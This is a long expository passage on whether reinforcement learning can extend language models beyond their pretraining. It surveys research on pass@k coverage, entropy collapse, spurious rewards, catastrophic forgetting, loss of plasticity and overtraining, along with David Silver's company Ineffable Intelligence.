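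At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored enough for a silver medal. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took days on some of them. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations of each and trained on those before returning to the original.

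This doesn't show that the human material was necessary, since it isn't a comparison with an otherwise identical system that lacked it.

### What separates the cases?

Human data was dispensable in Go and very useful in StarCraft, and the full game of Diplomacy is hard to play well with people without it. Four conditions account for most of the difference:

| Task | Can a computer simulate it exactly? | Is the reward clear? | Does random play ever succeed? | Do other people's conventions affect success? |
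|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes | Often, in self-play | No |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Mostly not |
| Minecraft diamonds | Yes | Yes | Depends on controls and intermediate rewards | No |
| No-press Diplomacy | The rules, but not the people | Yes | Often, in self-play | Yes |
| Formal proofs | Yes | Yes | Only on easy problems | Not whether a proof is valid |
| Open-ended language and work | Usually not | Often not | Almost never | Usually |

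A perfect simulator matters because trial and error takes so many attempts. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Nobody could run a refund desk millions of times from the same starting position to see which decision worked best.

In open-ended work, the reward is often a rating or a partial test. A model that starts without human data would almost never write a good report by chance, so it would rarely get a reward to learn from. A developer might make early success more common by starting with simpler tasks, much as DreamerV3 was rewarded for intermediate milestones in Minecraft. But someone has to design those tasks, and they bring human knowledge into the training even if the model never sees human text.

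Conventions are the hardest obstacle to training without human data, because language consists of them. "Refund" means what customers and companies take it to mean, and an agent could not discover that by practicing alone. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in English, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. When both agents kept learning from their conversations with each other, they drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed after it had learned to imitate people.

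This is a strong argument for learning from people, though not necessarily for pretraining on text. An agent could learn conventions by dealing with people directly, as a child does. But an agent that starts by producing random tokens would need a great many conversations, and each one takes somebody's time. Text records the same conventions and is already available.

Programming falls somewhere between Go and a refund desk in how well it suits training without human data. A computer can run a program, return to an earlier state and report whether the tests pass, so much of the work has a good simulator and a usable reward. But random code almost never passes a test, and other programmers have to be able to read what the agent writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is known for learning to reason without human demonstrations of reasoning, but it still started from a base model trained on human text.

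### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the most ambitious current attempt to do without human data. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in Europe. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

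Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. His agents would use transition models and keep adapting over months or years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he, too, compares human data to a fossil fuel. He says it provided an incredible shortcut, but thinks systems that learn for themselves would be like a renewable source, with no limit on how much they can learn.

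Silver was also a senior member of the AlphaStar team, and Kahn reports that three of the six people named as cofounders in September had worked on it too. Some of the company's founders therefore saw first-hand that learning from scratch went badly in StarCraft. They may believe that better algorithms and more computing power would now change that result, and the limited StarCraft tests can't rule this out.

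Press coverage in 2026 describes the company's money, staff and plans but no research results. In June, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it had "no product". Folha de Pernambuco mentions robotics and electricity grids as possible uses. An electricity grid follows known physical laws and gives measurable results, so success there would extend AlphaGo Zero's result to a more useful problem. It would be weaker evidence about language models than an agent that learned from scratch to do work that requires understanding what people want.

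## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its pretraining?

For language models, the most direct test is to train a pretrained model with reinforcement learning and measure how much it improves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt. Its developers applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They asked only that the model write out some reasoning before its answer.

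At each of 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human entrant's score. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the developers attribute to its pretraining on text in both languages.

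These are large gains, but the base model was already right on nearly one attempt in six. Average accuracy can rise because a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or because it starts to solve problems it never could before. If only the first happens, human text limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, as one would expect from Sutton's historical argument.

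### More reliable or more capable?

Pass@k can separate the two. Suppose that a base model solves each of 100 problems with a probability of 0.05. After reinforcement learning it solves 70 of them with a probability of 0.6 and never solves the other 30. The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is then

before: 1 − 0.95ᵏ

after: 0.7 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ)

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before | After |
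|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 4 | 19% | 68% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 70% |

The trained model is more than eight times as accurate on a single attempt, yet the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, accuracy on the training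 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their evidence includes perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, which is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, as did the base model's own more typical answers. But this comparison used only two problems with 16 answers each, which is weak evidence for a general claim about where reasoning comes from.

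A definition of "already present" also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a learner that picks tokens at random would eventually write any answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The base models they tested found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

With many attempts, a model is also more likely to guess a correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

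A lost solution matters only if someone could have recognised it. A mathematician with a proof checker can run the base model 256 times and keep the one valid proof. A customer asking about a refund gets one reply, so raising the chance that it is correct from 5% to 42% matters far more than having one correct reply among 256. But the loss is serious for a system that is supposed to keep learning from reward, because it would learn next from its rare successes.

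### Why the variety disappears

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's choices. Researchers measure the variety of its next-token choices by their entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

If a model gives two tokens equal probability, H is 0.69. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, H is 0.056, and if only one token is possible, H is zero. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in H early in training. *What Broke & Why* describes the feedback loop that causes it. Training raises the probability of responses that worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes, and then reinforces an even narrower set of responses.

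Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured the fall in eleven open models from four families, trained without a penalty for leaving the starting policy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a summary of their paper, reports that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Performance R followed entropy closely:

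R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. As H approaches zero, R approaches b − a, so the formula predicts a ceiling. The model in effect uses up its variety to become more accurate, and when the variety is gone it stops improving.

Entropy collapse also damages the model's probabilities. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe collapse are worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less well. The collapse comes mainly from tokens that training makes more likely because they were part of successful answers. In the refund example, a reward for matching the record pushed the model towards certainty in much the same way.

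The loss of entropy doesn't fully explain the loss of coverage, however. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model. A model can also improve without its entropy collapsing. On the *Recipe* page of the documentation for verl, a training library, Cui's team reports that two methods for controlling the collapse beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% on one with 32 billion.

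### Does longer training help?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. NVIDIA tested this on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and took roughly 16,000 hours of processor time. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference model. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a copy of the current model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point.

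Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. In a related paper, ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that such training can greatly expand a model's reasoning, and that the earlier negative results came from fields the model's pretraining had already covered well.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this on the same series of models, with some of the people behind ProRL among them. They gave the model from before the NVIDIA training and the one from after it thousands of attempts at most questions, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. For the second version of the NVIDIA model, the counts were:

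| Solved at least once | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only after the training | 9 | 39 |
| Only before the training | 62 | 113 |
| By neither | 127 | 666 |

In total, the model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these changes must be due to luck, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts will be solved in only about 63% of sets of 8,192 attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real.

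The ratio of losses to gains makes the result look worse than it was, though. The starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so training could add at most 841. After training, the model could solve about 5.7% of those 841 but could no longer solve about 6.8% of the 2,563. The same training might have shown a net gain on a test made up mostly of questions the starting model couldn't solve.

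Results varied widely between tasks. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a graph, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, and both models solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the first version of the NVIDIA model stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, it scored 28% on the first attempt and the other model scored 4%, but after 1,024 attempts it had reached 30% and the other model 40%.

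#### Imitation sometimes adds more

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

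Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the answers of a stronger one. They found that the distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. So imitation can take a model well beyond its own pretraining when the model it imitates has learned from experience. Sutton's copied robots would benefit in a similar way, though engineers would copy their weights instead of their answers.

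#### Easy problems may do the damage

Several papers from 2026 suggest that the loss comes partly from which problems developers train on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems the model often solved could lower pass@256, and the decline was larger for the easier groups. In ordinary training, some previously unsolvable problems became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

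A model can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. So the useful problems were probably ones the model could solve occasionally, and more practice on easy ones mostly made it repeat itself.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tried to keep the model from losing its ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the benefit came from preventing this loss. The method doesn't create new ability, which the paper says requires something else, such as distillation, search, tools or a staged curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a staged curriculum, because the cold start keeps ordinary RLVR from learning on the problems for which the model most needs a new way of reasoning.

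### New combinations of old skills

Competition problems are a poor test of whether a skill is new, because nobody knows everything that was in the pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing their own skills, each a function that changes a string of letters. For instance, f might reverse the string, turning "cat" into "tac", and g might double each letter, turning "tac" into "ttaacc". The model first learned individual functions. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which used rewards for working out the result of applying one function after another.

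The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen together, and then longer chains than any it had seen during reinforcement learning. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. This is some of the clearest evidence that trial and error can teach a language model something that imitating the same material doesn't.

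*OMEGA* (2025) found much less of this in mathematics. Reinforcement learning greatly improved single skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined two of them. Accuracy didn't improve on problems that needed both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. When a problem required a kind of solution unlike those in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The string functions always combine by feeding one result into the next, whereas two pieces of mathematics can fit together in many ways, and finding the right one is often most of the difficulty.

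Sceptics say that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that in arithmetic it changes the model's final outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents its errors. But sharpening can produce new results when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the difficulty a "Multiplicative Barrier". If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability

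pⁿ

If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p = 0.7, a single attempt succeeds about 0.08% of the time, and 256 attempts produce a correct solution only about 18% of the time. If practice on shorter problems raises p to 0.95, a single attempt succeeds about 36% of the time, and at least one of 256 attempts almost always succeeds. The model now solves problems it rarely solved before by using steps it already knew, just as AlphaGo Zero learned to play better using moves that the rules of Go already allowed.

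### What a controlled experiment shows

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, examined these conflicting results in one experiment by controlling all the training data. They generated word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo, and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations required. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct, so lucky guesses did not count.

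The base model occasionally solved problems of 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those of 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model, each on a different range of difficulty. On problems of up to 10 operations, single-attempt accuracy improved but pass@128 never did, whichever range the copy was trained on. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. On harder problems, training at 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, including on problems of 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points.

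They conclude that reinforcement learning adds real capability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. These conditions explain most of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mainly used standard tests that pretraining had prepared their models for, whereas Yuan and colleagues used combinations that their model hadn't practised. The large gains on NVIDIA's logic puzzles fit this pattern only partly, because the model could already solve many of the puzzles before reinforcement learning, given enough attempts.

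In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested what a model must already have read for reinforcement learning to transfer its skill to a new kind of story. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about a zoo or one about teachers in a school. They varied how often pretraining included the simplest problems in the second kind of story, then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds. When these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer. At 1%, it transferred even to problems requiring 20 operations.

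This result supports Patel's defence of pretraining more directly than Olympiad medals do, because the researchers changed only the pretraining. It doesn't show that the prior must come from people, since a program generated all the text. Even 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice at two-operation problems.

The best preparation for reinforcement learning may also include a mid-training phase after pretraining, in which the model still learns by imitation. In this setting, mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's competence, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, with the same total computation.

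These models were about 300 times smaller than Olmo 3's main reasoning model and were trained only on arithmetic problems. Real pretraining text has no neat scale of difficulty, so a developer can't easily tell where the limit of a large model's ability is, except by having it try many problems and counting its successes.

### How much the base model decides

The same rewards can improve two base models by very different amounts. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama mostly didn't.

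Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or beat Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they showed the habits. This fits poorly with Sutton's definition of a prior as a belief about some truth. Wrong solutions gave Llama a useful start because they taught it a way of working that reinforcement learning could later improve.

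#### Rewards by coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the reward itself sometimes hardly matters. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, the ceiling for a token with probability 0.01 is 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the ceiling would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random updates, this can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code, and this habit rose from 65%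 of answers to over 90%. If the habit helps with mathematics, random updates that strengthen it would improve the model's results.

Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, sets out two others. One is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. The other explanation is that stronger models in general gain from random rewards. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

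Part of the gain may come from using the right format rather than from better mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to the format of the prompt. A model that starts with the wrong format can improve a great deal just by adopting the right one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

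*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the oddity to test what a model could already do. Its experiments gave versions of OLMo 2 random rewards on questions made of meaningless tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The rewards carried no information about correct answers in either case, so the difference had to come from the instruction and what the model had learned earlier.

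Whichever explanation is right, random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. If a model trained on them still becomes more accurate on new problems, the knowledge must have come from its earlier training, and Sutton's claim that text supplies none becomes very hard to defend. Contamination weakens this evidence, because the model may be remembering published answers, which is much less useful than being able to work them out. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer test. A developer therefore can't conclude from a rise in accuracy on an old benchmark that the model has learned anything from its rewards.

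### Can a model go beyond its sources?

The Olympiad medals that Patel cites aren't strictly discoveries, because the organisers already have the solutions. A new proof would be better evidence, since the training text could not contain it. It would refute the idea that a system that starts by imitating people can never go beyond them. But it would be a weaker objection to Sutton than to most critics of language models, because he already makes an exception for mathematics.

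Patel gives a more demanding test in his summary of Sutton's side. He writes that a language model trained on data from 1900 "wouldn't be able to come up with relativity from scratch." Researchers could try this by pretraining a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it for something that people discovered later. If the model failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than a modern model is trained on, and the model might simply be weak. A success would be suspect if any later text had slipped into the training data.

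Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a small version of this test, with a cutoff by difficulty instead of date. Their model was pretrained on problems of up to 10 operations, and after reinforcement learning it could solve problems of up to 20. It failed on the new kind of story when pretraining had included no examples of it. This suggests that a model trained on old text could reach a new theory if the theory combined ideas already in the text, but would probably fail if the theory needed an idea that appeared nowhere in it.

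Special relativity falls somewhere in between. By 1900 physicists had published Maxwell's equations, the Michelson–Morley experiment's failure to detect motion through the ether, and early forms of the equations that Einstein later derived. But they still assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who observes them. Giving up an assumption isn't obviously a combination of known steps, and none of the experiments with strings or word problems tests it.

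The model would also need a reward, and Sutton's emphasis on ground truth helps only a little here, because the best available data can favour the wrong theory. In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity and favour a rival. Later experiments supported Einstein's theory. A learner rewarded for agreeing with the best data in 1906 would have been pushed away from relativity.

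## Can a pretrained model keep learning from its own experience?

A language model normally can't revise what it has learned as new evidence arrives, the way physicists came to accept Einstein's theory as measurements improved, because its weights stop changing when its developers release it. This is Sutton's most consistent complaint. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual", and that the rest of the field is weird for expecting PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns.

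### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed want continual learning mainly because of the big world hypothesis, which they set out in a 2024 paper. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious, since the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that even the two largest AI systems couldn't fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and the best one depends on the part of the world the agent is in.

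Suppose a model can store only one number, the chance that a refund arrives by Friday. For half the year the chance is 0.9, and for the other half, when the banks are busy, it is 0.3. The best fixed estimate is 0.6, which is always wrong by 0.3. A model that keeps adjusting will be close to the truth except for a short time after each change. A larger model could store both numbers and the dates when they apply, and would not need to adjust. According to the hypothesis, the world will always contain more such variation than an agent can store.

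The argument also holds only if the agent stays in one part of the world for a while. If busy and quiet days alternated unpredictably, a model with one number could do no better than 0.6. A language model that serves millions of people at once is in roughly this position, because their circumstances average out. A robot in one house or an assistant in one company would benefit much more from adjusting.

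Javed and Sutton expect the gap between an agent and the world to remain as computing power grows, partly because agents with more computing power can also sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to learn. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models converge on the same underlying picture of reality as they grow. If that idea is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation might cope with the real world without learning anything more.

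Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its "interactivity", a measure of how well it keeps adapting its behaviour, and argue that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

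That conclusion depends largely on the choice of goal. In the experiments, interactivity is how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as answering refund questions, might still do well after it stops learning if the questions don't change much.

### Losing old knowledge

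Developers could let a model learn continually by continuing to train it while people use it. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes.

A network with three weights might answer question A with w₁ + w₂ and question B with w₂ + w₃. The right answer to both is 1. The weights start at 1, 0 and 0, so the network gets A right and answers 0 to B. Training on B alone raises w₂ and w₃ equally until each is 0.5. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has risen to 1.5.

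Javed says updating a whole model on a single example does this kind of damage throughout the network. Developers reduce the damage by averaging updates over large batches of varied examples, but an agent that learns from its own experience usually has only one stream of data.

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to have the algorithm learn a separate step size for each weight. The step size determines how far the weight moves in each update. In the example, if w₂ has a step size near zero and w₃ has an ordinary one, training on B raises w₃ to 1 and leaves the answer to A almost unchanged. The weight to protect is easy to identify in this three-weight network, but in a network with a trillion weights the algorithm would have to work out from experience which ones to protect. Sutton offered no results from a language model to show that it can.

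### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues documented it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to build a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others, and moved on to a new pair. On early tasks it got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task it was doing no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. It was failing to learn tasks it would have learned easily at the start.

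Reinforcement learning produced the same problem. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and after the first change the robot did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most units in its network, the simple elements that the weights connect, had become dormant.

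Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to change each weight. It starts from random weights, and the researchers think that networks gradually use up the variety that this randomness provides. Their version keeps adding more:

1. After each ordinary update, the algorithm revises a running score u for the usefulness of every hidden unit:

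   u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit that is rarely active or has weak connections gets a low score.
2. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change the network's output.
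4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, since its zero outgoing weights would otherwise give it the lowest score.

In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. The experiment added new image classes five at a time until the network had to distinguish 100. The standard network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated that gap. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot walking. The penalty alone preserved plasticity fairly well in several of the tests, so random replacement isn't the only remedy.

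None of these experiments involved a language model, because a systematic study would have required too many expensive training runs. Dohare and colleagues also note that plasticity loss may not occur when a network learns only a few tasks. A language model that its developers update a few times may never lose plasticity, but an agent that learns for years, as Sutton wants, probably would. The class experiment also kept training the network on the old classes, so it doesn't show whether continual backpropagation prevents forgetting.

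### Can there be too much pretraining?

Javed has no objection to long pretraining, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that it can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They gave the same kind of fine-tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned models didn't. After training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version did about as well as one pretrained on half as much text.

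Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They pretrained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighs this growing sensitivity, but eventually the sensitivity outweighs the benefit, and longer pretraining makes the model worse after it is modified.

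This could be evidence for Sutton's historical argument, since human text first helps the model and then makes it harder to teach. But the problem may come from how developers train on the text. They usually lower the learning rate, the overall step size, towards the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) studied SmolLM3, a model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. The model's sensitivity to weight changes stayed flat until the learning rate fell, and then rose sharply, as did forgetting after fine-tuning.

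Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the amount of text alone, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. But longer runs make more updates at low learning rates, which could reconcile the two results.

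Overtraining's practical importance for large models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they left reinforcement learning to later work.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning may itself reduce forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings each for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

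The explanation starts with the fact that a task usually has many correct answers. Suppose that a base model answers the apple problem with one correct wording 30% of the time, another correct wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 60%. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old is then

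0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

No other policy that is always right has a smaller divergence. Fine-tuning on examples in which people always used the less common wording would push the model towards giving that wording every time. That policy is also always right, but it is much further from the original, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct policy closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. The Bayesian formula for an imitation prior gives the same policy in the limit as β approaches zero. In real runs, entropy collapse can concentrate the probability on fewer answers than the theorem suggests.

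They then tested whether distance explains forgetting. In a small experiment, networks labelled pictures of handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, and likewise for odd ones, so a network could succeed in many ways. How far a network diverged from the original on this task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%. The divergence here is measured in the opposite direction from the example above, but with the digits, both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

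Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when its examples were close to what the model already did. It caused even less than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues used labels calculated to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. A language model that imitated the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning retained about as much as that model did. So the source of the training examples matters more than whether the method is imitation or reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models, and found that examples only roughly matching the model's current behaviour can also help.

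Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute how much of this advantage is real. They argue that researchers often choose training settings that maximise the score on the new task and ignore what the model loses. In one test, a supervised run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier ability. On one of Chen, Razin and colleagues' tasks, carefully tuned supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's score with almost no forgetting. These results are hard to reconcile completely with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also compared many settings. It seems safest to conclude that learning from its own answers makes a model less likely to forget, but that ordinary fine-tuning can prevent much of this loss with suitable settings.

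Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines demonstrations with the model's own answers. One copy of the model is given a demonstration, and another answers without it. Training then moves the second copy's token probabilities towards the first's at each token of the second copy's answer. Joshi and colleagues found this method less sensitive to the choice of settings than ordinary fine-tuning, but neither was clearly better once they had tuned both.

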